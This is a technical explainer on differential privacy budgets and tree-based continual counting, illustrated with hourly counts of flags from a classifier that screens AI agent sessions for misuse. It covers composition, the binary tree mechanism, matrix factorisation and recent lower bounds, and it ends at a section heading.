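# Privacy budgets for continuous monitoring of AI agents

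## What is a privacy budget, and why does repeated reporting use it up?

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about published statistics. It holds when the published output would be almost as likely if any one person's data were different or absent, so nobody can learn much about that person from the output. A privacy budget is the total privacy loss that a data holder allows across all releases that draw on the same person's data. Differential privacy was defined in 2006, and early work mostly applied it to a fixed database. In *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010) studied statistics that the data holder recomputes repeatedly. Publishing updated statistics as data arrive is called continual release, or continual observation.

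### A monitor that counts flags

Suppose a company sells access to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. A classifier screens every session and flags the ones that look suspicious. Once an hour, a monitor publishes the number of new flags. Other companies and governments might want these counts, because a sudden rise could be an early sign of an attack.

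The example is invented, but its parts are real. Anthropic (2025) built a tailored classifier after finding a cybercrime operation that relied on agentic tools for active support. AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Confirmed cases are also rare. One Anthropic analysis is based on 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber-related violations since March 2025. A count of only the serious cases would often be zero or one, and small counts are especially sensitive.

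An hourly count can reveal who was flagged even though it contains no names. Suppose the running total rises from 41 flags at two o'clock to 44 at three. A customer knows that its own agents set off two of the three new flags, and that only one other firm was running agents at the time. By subtracting, it learns that the classifier flagged the other firm. The Belfer Center (2024) gives a medical example, in which an attacker who knows everything about 99 of the 100 people in a database needs only the exact number of diabetics to work out whether the last person has diabetes.

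Restricting questions to large groups does not protect individuals. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) give the example of two counts over a whole medical database, the number of people with the sickle cell trait and the number of people with the trait who are not named Mr. X. Together, the counts reveal whether Mr. X has the trait. Refusing to answer suspicious pairs of questions does not solve the problem, because a refusal can itself reveal information and a computer may have no feasible way to detect every such pair. Time series have the same weakness. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2017) studies whether an attacker with some prior knowledge can tell if a particular person is included in counts of people or vehicles at given places, released hourly, such as 99 taxis in Union Square between nine and ten on a Friday.

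### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one protected unit. That unit might be a single flag or everything one customer's agents ever do, and the choice has a large effect on cost. Let M be the publishing procedure. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and y and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

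The data are fixed, so the probabilities come from random choices inside M. In the running example, x could be today's log and y the same log with one flag removed.

When δ is zero, ε limits how far any output can shift the odds. If a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the classifier flagged a certain session, an output with ε = 0.1 can raise that to at most 52.5%, and one with ε = 1 to at most 73%. This holds whatever else the reader knows, including every other entry in the log, so the subtraction trick becomes much less effective. Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026), in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, analyse this attacker, who subtracts all the known inputs from the published running counts and is left with one unknown bit plus noise.

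A mechanism can satisfy the definition with a small allowance δ and still publish someone's raw data. Harrison and Leeman (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, recall the "catastrophe mechanism", which does this to one of n people chosen at random, with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. The usual advice is therefore to set δ far below 1/n. A δ of one in a million, a common textbook value, is too large for a provider with several million customers.

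Protecting individual records requires some randomness, unless the output never depends on the data. Suppose a procedure without randomness gives different outputs on two datasets. If we change the first dataset into the second one record at a time, then at some step changing a single record must change the output. An attacker who knows all the other records can then work out that one from the output.

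The guarantee does not cover every harm. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, a smoker's insurance premium may rise, but Dwork and Roth do not count this as a privacy loss, because the study would have reached the same result without that smoker. Likewise, if the number of flags jumps on the day a new agent tool comes out, all users of the tool may come under suspicion, and differential privacy does not protect them from that.

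### How much noise, and who adds it

The amount of noise depends on the statistic's sensitivity, which is the most that one protected unit can change it. If the unit is one flag, a count of flags has sensitivity 1. The standard method adds a random number z from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero and has density proportional to e^(−|z|/b). The scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε. For the flag count, b = 1/ε, so changing the true count by one changes the likelihood of any published value by a factor of at most e^(1/b) = e^ε.

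For ε = 0.1, the scale is 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 14.1. The noise exceeds 30 in either direction about one time in twenty, or roughly once a day for an hourly monitor. Its scale is the same however many sessions there are, so it barely affects a true count of 5,000 but obscures a true count of 3.

The main alternative to Laplace noise is Gaussian noise, which is drawn from the bell curve. It gives the guarantee only with a positive δ, and for a single count the textbook formula requires more noise than Laplace, with a standard deviation of about 53 at ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million. Gaussian noise has an advantage when one person can affect many counts, because it scales with the square root of the sum of the squares of the changes that person can cause, while Laplace noise scales with the sum of those changes.

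Once the company has added noise to a count, anyone can process the result without using more of the privacy budget, provided that nobody goes back to the raw log. This property is called post-processing. For example, the company can round the noisy count, plot it, or sound an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

All this assumes the central model, in which a trusted collector holds the true data and adds noise to the totals. In the local model, each device adds noise before anything leaves it, as Apple's phones do. The oldest version is a survey technique called randomized response. Each respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails; on heads, the respondent flips again and says yes or no according to the second coin. This gives ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and the surveyor can still estimate the true share by doubling the fraction of yeses and subtracting a half. The estimate is much less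 accurate, though. With 10,000 sessions, a count of flags obtained this way has a standard error of about 87, against 1.3 for a trusted collector at the same ε. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) still specifies the local model for usage statistics from AI systems that run on customers' own hardware, where the collector should not see raw data. The company in the running example sees the sessions anyway, so the central model suits it better, but that model protects only the published counts. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST that became final in 2025, warn that a breach of the raw data completely nullifies the guarantee for that dataset.

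### How the losses add up

Composition is the set of rules for calculating the total privacy loss of several releases. The simplest rule is to add their epsilons and add their deltas. The epsilons add because, when two releases use independent noise, the probability of seeing both outputs is the product of the separate probabilities, so the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ multiply to give e^(ε₁+ε₂).

Suppose a company publishes one count a day at ε = 0.1, and the same person can change each day's count by one. After a year, the total ε is 365 × 0.1 = 36.5. That guarantee is close to worthless, since e^36.5 is about seven thousand trillion. A budget of 1 would have run out after ten days.

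Addition is too pessimistic over long runs, though. It assumes that every release leaks as much as it can, always in the direction of the truth. In fact the noise sometimes points the attacker the wrong way. Define the privacy loss of an output as the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two neighbouring datasets. Each release has a loss somewhere between −ε and ε, and its average is at most ε(e^ε − 1), only about 0.0105 when ε = 0.1. Over k releases the averages add up, but the fluctuations around them partly cancel and grow only with the square root of k. The advanced composition theorem in Dwork and Roth turns this into a bound. For k releases that each satisfy ε, and an extra allowance δ′, the total is

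ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With k = 365, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = one in a million, the two terms are 10.04 and 3.84, so the year's total is about 13.9, compared with 36.5 by plain addition. For a provider with many millions of customers, a δ′ of one in a billion would be more prudent, and that brings the total to 16.1. With δ′ at one in a million, plain addition gives the smaller total for the first 34 days. The company may use whichever bound is lower.

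Even 13.9 is a poor guarantee, because it allows odds to shift by a factor of about a million. If the total for the year is fixed at 1 instead, simple addition requires noise with a standard deviation of 516 in each daily count. Advanced composition cuts this to about 147, and adding Gaussian noise to the year's 365 counts as a single list cuts it to about 101. That is about a fifth of the noise required under simple addition, but the daily counts are still useless unless they run into the thousands.

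The rules also hold across organisations. Dwork and Roth give the example of Bob, who appears in 10,000 unconnected databases over his life. To keep his total privacy loss within 1, except with a tiny probability, each database may use about 1/801. Simply adding the losses would allow each only 1/10,000. They say 1/801 is essentially the best possible unless the owners coordinate. The same accounting applies within a single agent session, because the agent may query a private database many times. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) lists a budget for the whole session as an open problem.

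### Averaging the noise away

A simple attack shows that these totals reflect a real loss of privacy, not just cautious proofs. An operator could republish last January's count of flags, which no longer changes, every day with fresh Laplace noise of standard deviation 14.1. A reader learns little from a single value, but the average of 365 values has a standard error of 14.1/√365, or 0.74.

An attacker who knows every flag but one has only two candidates for the true count, and they differ by one. Choosing the candidate nearer to the average of a year's daily releases gives the right answer about three times in four. If the monitor published the count every hour instead, a year would produce 8,760 values, the error of their average would fall to 0.15, and the attacker would almost never be wrong. The bound of 13.9 is a worst case, and this particular attack does not reach it within a year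 of daily releases. Still, repeated reporting weakens privacy, and no cleverer choice of noise prevents this. Dwork and Roth stress that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy under any technique, including differential privacy.

When a number stays fixed, the easy remedy is to add noise once and repeat the same noisy answer. *BR-MoE* (2026), a design for analysing network traffic, works this way, keeping a persistent ledger that it debits for every fresh noisy measurement. When the remaining budget is too small for a new measurement, it returns either an old result labelled with its age or nothing. Reusing an old result uses none of the budget because it is post-processing. The telemetry design in *Separating Intelligence from Inference* simply refuses any transmission that would exceed the cap. Both rules protect the budget, but an early-warning system no longer gives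 early warning if it goes silent or shows last month's figure.

### When the losses do not add up

The totals so far assume that a person can appear in every release. Often, though, releases draw on data that do not overlap, and then their privacy losses do not add up. This rule is called parallel composition. In the running example, each flag belongs to one hour, so removing it changes one hourly count by one and leaves the others unchanged. The whole table of hourly counts therefore has sensitivity 1, just as a single count does. The company can add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each hourly count for a total privacy loss of ε per flag, whether the table covers a day or ten years. (If neighbouring datasets may also differ by moving a flag from one hour to another, two counts change and the privacy loss doubles.)

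The theorem for disjoint data helps the monitor a great deal, but it is easy to apply too broadly. The privacy loss is ε for each flag, so a customer whose agents draw flags in ten different hours has a total loss of 10ε. Strufe (2023) warns that the original theorem does not translate well to other choices of what to protect.

The rule also fails when the published numbers overlap. *Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring* (Finkbeiner and Scheerer, 2026) gives the example of a daily average of user ratings over the past three days. One rating can move by 17 points and falls into three windows, so the noise is calibrated to a sensitivity of 51. By the same logic, if a monitor every hour publishes the number of flags from the last 24 hours, each flag is counted in 24 of the published numbers. A running total is worse, because a flag from the first hour is part of every total the monitor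 publishes.

Suppose the hourly monitor runs for a year under a total budget of 1, and one customer can change every hourly count by one. Advanced composition, with δ′ at one in a million, then requires noise with a standard deviation of about 720 flags on every count. Over ten years, that rises to about 2,300. Customers keep returning during that time, and a running total keeps including old flags, so one customer can affect many releases. If each release needs new noise and its own share of the budget, the noise will overwhelm the counts long before the monitor is shut down. The next question is whether releases can share noise instead.

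## How does tree-based counting publish a running total with little noise?

The company can share noise across releases by adding it to the pieces of a total instead of to the total itself. The binary tree mechanism, or tree mechanism, does this by grouping time into nested blocks, adding noise once to the number of flags in each block, and summing a few of those noisy counts to get each running total. Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2010, and Chan, Shi and Song proposed a closely related counter the same year in *Private and Continual Release of Statistics*. The guarantee in this section is event-level, meaning it protects a single flag and not everything one customer's agents do.

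### Eight hours of flags

Suppose the classifier raises 3, 0, 1, 2, 0, 4, 1 and 2 flags in eight successive hours. The mechanism uses 15 blocks: the eight single hours, the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, the four-hour blocks 1–4 and 5–8, and the full stretch 1–8. The blocks form a binary tree, with the full stretch at the top and the single hours at the bottom, because each block longer than an hour splits into two equal halves.

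To publish the total after hour 7, the company adds the noisy counts for three blocks: hours 1–4, which hold 6 flags; hours 5–6, which hold 4; and hour 7, which holds 1. The true total is 11, so the published number is 11 plus three random errors. The company finds the blocks by writing the hour as a sum of powers of two. Since 7 = 4 + 2 + 1, the total after hour 7 uses a block of four hours, a block of two, and a single hour, in that order. The total after hour 6 needs two blocks, and the total after hour 8 needs only one. A total needs as many blocks as its hour has 1s in binary, so no total in the first 8,192 hours needs more than 13.

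The privacy loss depends on how many blocks contain the same flag. A flag in hour 6 lies in one block of each size: hour 6, 5–6, 5–8 and 1–8. Removing it changes four of the 15 counts by one each, so the table has sensitivity 4. Adding Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to every count makes the table ε-differentially private. The running totals are sums of these noisy counts, so by post-processing the company can publish all of them with no further privacy loss.

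The horizon, T, is the number of time steps a mechanism is planned to run for. Harrison and Leeman give the noise scale as (1 + ⌊log₂ T⌋)/ε, where the brackets mean rounding down. Doubling the horizon adds one block size, which raises the scale by only 1/ε.

Because the totals share noise, an attacker cannot remove it by averaging them. For example, the totals after hours 5, 6 and 7 all include the same noisy count for the block covering hours 1–4, so averaging them does not reduce that count's error.

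### Three methods over a year

Suppose the monitor publishes a running total every hour for 8,192 hours, a little over eleven months, at ε = 1. The simplest method adds fresh noise to every total. A flag from the first hour is part of all 8,192 totals, so the Laplace scale is 8,192 and the standard deviation is about 11,600. With δ at one in a million, Gaussian noise would reduce the standard deviation to about 380, which is still large.

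Another method publishes noisy hourly counts and adds them up. Each flag belongs to one hour, so a scale of 1 is enough, but every hour adds its own error to the sum. After t hours the total's standard deviation is √(2t), which reaches 128 at the end.

The tree has 14 block sizes over this horizon, so each block gets noise of scale 14, with a standard deviation of 19.8. A total combines at most 13 blocks, so its standard deviation is at most 19.8 × √13, or about 71.

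The table gives the largest standard deviation that any total reaches under each method, with Laplace noise and ε = 1.

| Hourly totals published | Fresh noise on every total | Adding noisy hourly counts | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 34 | 7 | 14 |
| 1,024 | 1,450 | 45 | 49 |
| 8,192 | 11,600 | 128 | 71 |
| 87,600 (ten years) | 124,000 | 419 | 96 |

The tree method works better over long horizons than short ones. Its noise rises by only about a third between eleven months and ten years, but over 1,024 hours it is slightly noisier than adding up hourly counts. The two methods are equally noisy at roughly 1,200 steps, or seven weeks of hourly totals. Changing ε does not move that point, because every entry in the table scales with 1/ε.

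Even in a long run, simple addition is less noisy at the start. After the first week of the 8,192-hour run, the noise in its total has a standard deviation of 18, compared with 34 for the tree, because the tree's blocks already carry the noise required for the full run.

The exact horizon also matters a little. A horizon of 1,024 hours needs an eleventh block size, which only the last total uses. Planning for 1,023 hours removes that size and lowers the noise in the tree's worst total to 45, level with simple addition. Likewise, planning for 8,191 hours instead of 8,192 lowers the maximum noise from 71 to 66.

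### Recent activity needs no tree

People who watch for attacks mostly want to know what happened recently, so a count of flags over the last 24 hours is more useful to them than a running total since launch. Because the 24-hour windows overlap, adding fresh Laplace noise to each window's count would require a standard deviation of 34. If the company instead adds up the last 24 noisy hourly counts, the standard deviation is √48, or about 7.

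That figure stays the same however many years the monitor runs, because each new hour adds one error and drops an old one. A seven-day window built the same way has a standard deviation of about 18. Subtracting two of the tree's totals 24 hours apart can give a much noisier result. Around hour 4,096, the two totals share almost no blocks, and their difference can have a standard deviation of about 82.

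The tree is better for sums over long periods, such as all flags since launch. For a warning system that looks at the past day or week, noisy hourly counts are simpler and more accurate.

### Running the mechanism hour by hour

The mechanism can process the stream as it arrives. In the version by Chan and colleagues, the program keeps only the blocks that make up the current total. After hour 7, these cover hours 1–4, hours 5–6 and hour 7. When hour 8 ends, the program merges all three with the new hour's count to form block 1–8, draws one noise value for it, and discards the smaller blocks. For each block, it stores an exact count for later merging and a noisy count for publication. It never holds two blocks of the same size, so 14 pairs of counts are enough for 8,192 hours.

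The noise in this version varies widely from hour to hour. The total after hour 4,095 uses 12 blocks and has a standard deviation of 69. One hour later, the total uses a single block and the standard deviation drops to 20. The difference between the two published totals includes 13 independent errors, so the published total can fall by dozens within an hour even though the true total never falls. In *Almost Tight Error Bounds on Differentially Private Continual Counting*, Henzinger, Upadhyay and Upadhyay (2022) list this unevenness as one of the tree's two main faults, along with the size of its average error. They consider it disqualifying for uses such as heart monitoring on a watch. It is less serious for flag counts, because the noise level at each hour is public and readers can widen their error margins to match.

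Dwork and colleagues' program instead starts its counter at a random number and adds the true hourly counts to it. Before publishing a total, it also adds one noise value for every smaller block that contains the current hour. With a horizon of 8,192 hours, every total includes 14 noise values, and their combined standard deviation is always 74.

To see why this protects a flag, suppose one flag disappears from hour t. Every true total from hour t onwards falls by one. The published numbers would stay the same if the noise were one higher on each block in a set that covers hour t to the end, which takes at most 13 blocks. Raising one noise value by 1 changes its likelihood by a factor of at most e^(ε/14), so the likelihood of the whole output changes by a factor of less than e^ε.

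Dwork and colleagues chose this design to protect the program's memory as well, a property they call pan-privacy. Someone who seizes the memory once, for example by subpoena, finds a noisy counter and some noise values but no exact counts. Pan-privacy would not help the company in the running example, which keeps the raw log.

Both designs rely on a trusted collector. In *Concurrent Shuffle Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, Tenenbaum, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) adapted the tree to a setting where users send encoded messages through shufflers, which mix many users' messages so that the server cannot tell who sent which. If one shuffler handles the batches one after another, the error grows roughly with the cube root of the number of users, and they proved that this is the best possible. If each level of the tree has its own shuffler and all of them run at once, the error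 again grows only with a power of the logarithm.

### Coarser steps and unknown horizons

The noise depends on the number of steps, not the time they cover, so a company can reduce it by updating less often. Harrison and Leeman describe a blocked tree, in which each leaf holds several steps and the published total stays constant until the leaf is complete. If each leaf holds 24 hours, 8,192 hourly steps become 341 daily ones. The tree then has nine block sizes, and its largest standard deviation falls from 71 to 36. Simply adding up the 341 noisy daily counts gives a standard deviation of 26, because the tree is less noisy than simple addition only when there are more steps.

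Blocking delays the published total, which omits everything since the last complete day. During an attack, that could be more flags than the noise would have hidden. In their theoretical analysis, Harrison and Leeman choose leaves of 1/ε steps, rounded up, so that the missing events stay small compared with the noise. That means one step per leaf at ε = 1 and 100 at ε = 0.01. They conclude that blocking improves how the error grows only when privacy is very strong.

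A standing monitor may also have no planned end date, but the tree's noise level depends on a time horizon chosen in advance. Overestimating the horizon adds little noise. If the company plans for 16,384 hours instead of 8,192, the largest standard deviation during the first 8,192 hours rises from 71 to 76.

A tree-based counter can also run without guessing in advance how long the stream will last. Andersson and Pagh (2023), in *A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation*, point to a general method by Chan and colleagues that extends any counter with a fixed horizon to an endless stream. This hybrid mechanism divides time into stretches that double in length (one hour, then two, then four) and runs a new tree in each. The running total is the sum of the noisy counts for all finished stretches and the current tree's total.

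Each flag belongs to only one stretch, so the privacy losses of the separate trees do not add up. If the top block of each finished tree serves as the count for its stretch, the standard deviation just before hour 8,192 is about 73, so not knowing the horizon adds almost no noise.

### Gaussian noise in the tree

Each flag changes 14 block counts by one, so Laplace noise must grow by a factor of 14 and Gaussian noise by only √14, or 3.7. Gaussian noise starts from a higher base, though. For one count at ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the exact condition that Harrison and Leeman restate requires a standard deviation of 4.22, against 1.41 for Laplace noise. (The textbook formula is more cautious and gives 5.30.)

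Each block therefore needs noise with a standard deviation of 15.8, and the noise in the worst total of the 8,192-hour run has a standard deviation of 57 instead of 71. With the more prudent δ of one in a billion, that 57 rises to about 74. The Laplace tree is then slightly better, and it doesn't need a δ.

### Other ways to divide up the sum

Blocks of two, four and eight hours are only one way to cut up a running total. The general approach, called matrix factorisation, starts by writing all the totals as a multiplication. Let x be the list of hourly counts and A the square table with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it, so that Ax is the list of running totals. Now choose two tables L and R whose product LR equals A. The company computes Rx, adds a list of noise values z, and publishes

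L(Rx + z) = Ax + Lz.

R determines which combinations of hours receive noise, and L determines how those combinations make up the totals. R also sets the amount of noise, because one flag changes Rx by one column of R. The error in each total depends on the amount of noise and on the matching row of L.

All the methods so far fit this scheme. Putting fresh noise on every total corresponds to R = A, with L as the identity, and a flag then changes too many of the noisy numbers. Adding up noisy hourly counts corresponds to L = A, with R as the identity, and a total then contains too many of the noisy numbers. The tree is a compromise between these two methods.

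Henzinger and colleagues use a more even compromise, setting both L and R to the square root of A. Each row of R gives weight 1 to the latest hour, 1/2 to the hour before, then 3/8, 5/16 and so on. Because the weights fall gradually, there are no block edges where the noise could jump. They show that for very long streams, the mean squared error is about ten times smaller than the Gaussian tree's. At 8,192 steps it is closer to six times smaller, with typical errors of 16 instead of 40.

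Such constant factors matter in practice because halving the noise at the same ε is roughly as good as halving ε at the same noise. Google used the tree mechanism to train a next-word prediction model on users' data with an ε of 8.90, a value that Henzinger and colleagues consider far too large.

Their method takes more computation because it has to keep a number for every past step, whereas the tree keeps about log₂ T numbers. Storing 8,192 numbers is trivial for one flag counter but a burden in model training, where each of millions of parameters needs its own sequence of noise.

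Andersson and Pagh therefore looked for a better tree that still uses little memory. They observed that running totals never use a block that is the right-hand half of a larger one, such as 5–8, so the mechanism can leave those blocks out. Some hours then fall into many of the remaining blocks and others into few, but the noise must be large enough to protect the hour that falls into the most.

The smooth binary mechanism uses a deeper tree and places data only in leaves whose position, written in binary, has as many zeros as ones. A tree with 65,536 leaves has 12,870 such leaves, enough for 8,192 steps. Each step's data then counts toward eight blocks and each running total adds up eight blocks, so the noise has the same variance at every step. That variance is about four times smaller than the standard tree's on very long streams, and nearly three times smaller at 8,192 steps.

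Pagh and Sejer (2026), in *A Fast Gaussian Mechanism under Continual Observation, with Applications*, found that the 2010 design by Dwork and colleagues does slightly better still with Gaussian noise. The improvement comes from a tighter version of the argument about the missing flag, in which they change noise values by one half instead of raising up to 13 of them by 1. They raise the noise at the top of the tree, which affects every total, lower it on blocks that cover the hours before the flag, and raise it on blocks that cover the flag's hour and everything after it. Earlier totals then stay the same and later totals rise by one, as required.

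This shifts 15 noise values by one half each, and the squares of those shifts add up to 3.75. The standard Gaussian tree has to allow for a sum of 14. The variance of every total is (log₂ T + 1)(log₂ T + 2)/4 times that of a single Gaussian count with the same guarantee.

The table compares the Gaussian methods for 8,192 totals at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The typical error is the root mean square error over all totals.

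| Method | Largest standard deviation | Typical error | Numbers kept in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tree | 57 | 40 | about log₂ T |
| Smooth binary mechanism | 34 | 34 | about log₂ T |
| Fast Gaussian mechanism | 31 | 31 | about log₂ T |
| Square-root factorisation | 17 | 16 | about T |

Pagh and Sejer expect similar results for Laplace noise, and the accuracy gain carries over. Fifteen shifts of one half add up to 7.5, so each block needs Laplace noise of scale 7.5 instead of the usual 14. Every total then has a standard deviation of about 40, and the privacy guarantee needs no δ. The tree also becomes more accurate than adding up hourly counts after less than ten days of hourly totals, instead of about seven weeks.

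The "fast" in the name refers to speed when a monitor has many counters that people rarely read. A company might keep a separate count for every combination of country, tool and type of attack, and read only a few of them in any hour. Earlier methods either updated the noise of every counter at every step or needed about log₂ T operations for each value read. The new mechanism produces each value in constant time, however many steps the reader has skipped.

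For each counter, the program stores partial sums of the noise along the path from the top of the tree to the last hour read. When someone reads a later hour, the program finds the block where the new path branches off. If it has not yet stored the partial sum at that block, it draws one from the normal distribution given the stored values on either side (a Brownian bridge). One more normal draw covers the rest of the path. The results have exactly the same distribution as if the program had generated all the noise from the beginning.

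With Laplace noise, improvements of this kind can only reduce the error by a constant factor, because Bairaktari and colleagues proved that no mechanism's worst error grows more slowly with the horizon than the tree's.

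## How accurate can a private running count be at best?

It took sixteen years to prove that no private counter can beat the tree by more than a constant factor. Without a δ, the tree's worst error grows as (log T)², where T is the horizon. In 2010, Dwork and colleagues proved only that any counter without a δ must have an error of at least log(T)/ε, up to a constant factor. The gap between the tree's error and the proven limit was therefore a factor of log T, or √log T with Gaussian noise and a fixed δ.

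In July 2026, Bairaktari and colleagues closed the gap for fixed δ. Their bound also held without a δ, but in that case it fell short of the tree's error by a factor of √log T. Harrison and Leeman removed that shortfall in September, and Bairaktari's group published a different proof of the same result. Upadhyay (2026) writes in *On GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on Differentially Private Continual Counting* that Bairaktari's group had mentioned its proof privately before Harrison and Leeman's preprint appeared, and credits the Harrison–Leeman proof to ChatGPT 6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Harrison and Leeman write that they started from the July result and used Astra and several of Google's Gemini models to find key parts of the argument.

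### Three measures of error

The results cover three measures, each taken on the stream of flags that makes it largest:

- **Worst-case error** is the largest error in any of the T published totals, averaged over the random noise.
- **Maximum squared error** is the average squared error of the least accurate total. For the tree, its square root is the "largest standard deviation" in the earlier tables.
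- **Mean squared error** averages the squared error over all T totals. Its square root is the "typical error" in the earlier table.

The table shows how fast each measure must grow for the best possible mechanism when ε is fixed and at most 1. It leaves out constant factors.

| Size of δ | Worst-case error | Mean or maximum squared error | Who proved the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | log²(T)/ε | log³(T)/ε² | Bairaktari and colleagues (worst-case only); Harrison and Leeman (all three) |
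| Above zero, up to 1/T | log²(T)/ε | log³(T)/ε² | Harrison and Leeman |
| From 1/T up to a small constant | log^(3/2)(T) · √log(ε/δ) / ε | log²(T) · log(ε/δ) / ε² | Harrison and Leeman |
| A small constant | log^(3/2)(T)/ε | log²(T)/ε² | Bairaktari and colleagues (worst-case); Henzinger and colleagues (squared) |

The tree reaches every one of these limits, with Laplace noise in the top two rows and Gaussian noise in the others. Data holders should keep δ very small anyway, so the second row is usually the relevant one. In that row, allowing a nonzero δ does not slow the growth of the error.

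### Why an accurate count gives an event away

The 2010 bound comes from an attack. Suppose the monitor runs for 8,192 hours at ε = 1 and δ = 0, and raises only eight flags, all in the same hour. The true total is 0 before that hour and 8 from then on. If every published total is off by less than 4, an observer can identify the hour by finding the first published total of 4 or more.

Privacy limits how often the observer can name the right hour. Removing eight flags changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e⁸, or about 2,981. If the observer could name the right hour at least half the time, whichever hour it is, then on a stream with no flags the observer would name each of the 8,192 hours with probability at least 1/5,962. Those probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible. So on some stream, at least one total must be off by 4 or more over half the time.

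This argument proves that there is one large error. The 2026 proofs show that unpredictable noise must be present on many timescales at once and that it accumulates.

In the version by Bairaktari and colleagues, the observer knows that a batch of D extra flags fell in either the second or the fourth quarter of the run, and tries to find out when. A batch in the second quarter raises every total in the third quarter by D and leaves the totals in the first quarter unchanged, while a batch in the fourth quarter affects neither. The observer can therefore tell which quarter contains the batch by comparing totals from the first and third quarters, unless noise changes the difference between them by an unpredictable amount about as large as D. The observer then divides the chosen quarter into four and repeats the test. In a 16-hour run, this search can end at hour 6, 8, 14 or 16.

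The observer follows each comparison with probability 3/4 and goes the other way with probability 1/4, because always following it would let one wrong comparison ruin the search, and the noise on different timescales may be correlated. Relative to tossing a coin, a correct comparison multiplies the chance of reaching the right hour by 1.5, and a wrong one halves it. If at most one comparison in 16 is wrong, the observer's advantage over blind guessing grows by a factor of about 1.4 per step. Privacy caps that advantage at roughly e^(εD). The number of steps grows with log T, so D must too, and the unpredictable shifts must be of order log(T)/ε on many timescales.

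These shifts add to the gap between the highest and lowest error within a stretch of hours. Joining two neighbouring stretches widens the gap, on average, by about the size of the unpredictable shift between them. Joining stretches in pairs until they cover the whole run takes about log T rounds. If a fixed fraction of those rounds each add log(T)/ε, the final gap is of order log²(T)/ε, and at least one total must be wrong by at least half that gap.

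A large δ weakens the attack because the δ that applies to a batch of flags grows with the size of the batch. At ε = 1, a batch of eight flags multiplies δ by about 1,700. A δ of one in a million becomes only 0.0017, but a δ of one in a thousand becomes about 1.7, and a probability bound above 1 rules nothing out. For large δ, the observer has to combine many weak measurements of a single flag instead. This forces a shift of only √log(T)/ε on each timescale, which produces the power 3/2.

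Harrison and Leeman also compare quarters that cannot contain the changed hour, but they start from a random stream and change it at a random place. They use the comparisons to score every candidate hour and mark the hours with high scores. They usually mark the changed hour if the totals are accurate, but can rarely do so if the mechanism is private. To cover squared error, they compare the average error in each quarter instead of the midpoint between its highest and lowest errors.

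In all of these attacks, the observer uses only the published totals, so the limits also apply if the company waits until the end of the year and releases all 8,192 totals at once. The difficulty comes from publishing so many overlapping totals, not from having to publish each one before seeing later flags.

### What the limits leave open

These results describe how fast the error grows, and they leave out constant factors that are large at realistic horizons. With T = 8,192 hourly totals and δ at one in a million, δ is below 1/T, so the Laplace tree is optimal by this measure. But at ε = 1 its largest standard deviation is 71, compared with 17 for the square-root factorisation.

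Harrison and Leeman's theorem does not show how much further the error could fall. At ε = 1, their proof requires a horizon of at least e^5500 steps, a number with about 2,400 digits. Even if the formula applied to 8,192 steps, its constant is so small that the lower bound on the error would be less than a trillionth of a flag.

Henzinger and colleagues give a more useful limit, but only for matrix factorisation with Gaussian noise. For 8,192 totals at the same ε and δ, their formula implies that no factorisation can have a typical error below about 13.6 flags. Their own method achieves 16, so there is little point in looking for a better factorisation, which could reduce the error by at most 15%. Their limit for all private mechanisms is much weaker, at about 0.06 flags, so a different kind of mechanism might still be considerably more accurate.

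### Easier tasks

A private running count can be more accurate when there are few events. For n events over T steps, a method that Dwork and others published in 2015 has an error of about log T + log² n, which is far below log² T when n is small. *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a video platform with a counter for each video. Most videos get few views, but the platform still wants frequent updates to catch a sudden surge.

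Cohen and colleagues proved that the error must be at least the smaller of n and log T, up to a constant. A monitor that always publishes zero has an error of n, so when n is below about log T, no private counter can reduce that error by more than a constant factor. A company that expects a handful of confirmed attacks a year would therefore gain little from a private hourly total of such serious incidents.

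For these sparse streams, it does help if the company waits until the run is over to publish all the totals. The error then depends on the horizon only through log* T, the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from T, to reach 1 or less. With base-2 logarithms, that number is 4 for 8,192 hours and stays at 4 up to 65,536 hours, about seven and a half years. It is 5 for any longer horizon a monitor could plausibly have.

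Another way to reduce the error, called privacy expiration, is to protect old data less. Suppose the company decides that a flag needs no protection once it is a week old. It can then publish the exact total of all older flags plus the noisy hourly counts for the last 168 hours. The only noise comes from the seven-day window and has a standard deviation of about 18 at ε = 1. But anyone who follows the releases can eventually work out the exact number of flags in every hour. Bairaktari and colleagues mention a version in which the guarantee weakens gradually as the data ages.

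A decaying sum keeps the full guarantee but gives old flags less weight. For a half-life of 24 hours, the company multiplies the last published figure by 0.97 every hour and adds the new noisy count. The old noise fades along with the old flags, so at ε = 1 the noise's standard deviation levels off at about 6 instead of growing with the horizon. Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2021) note in *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* that Bolot and others extended the tree mechanism to decaying sums.

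### Tracking the most common type of attack

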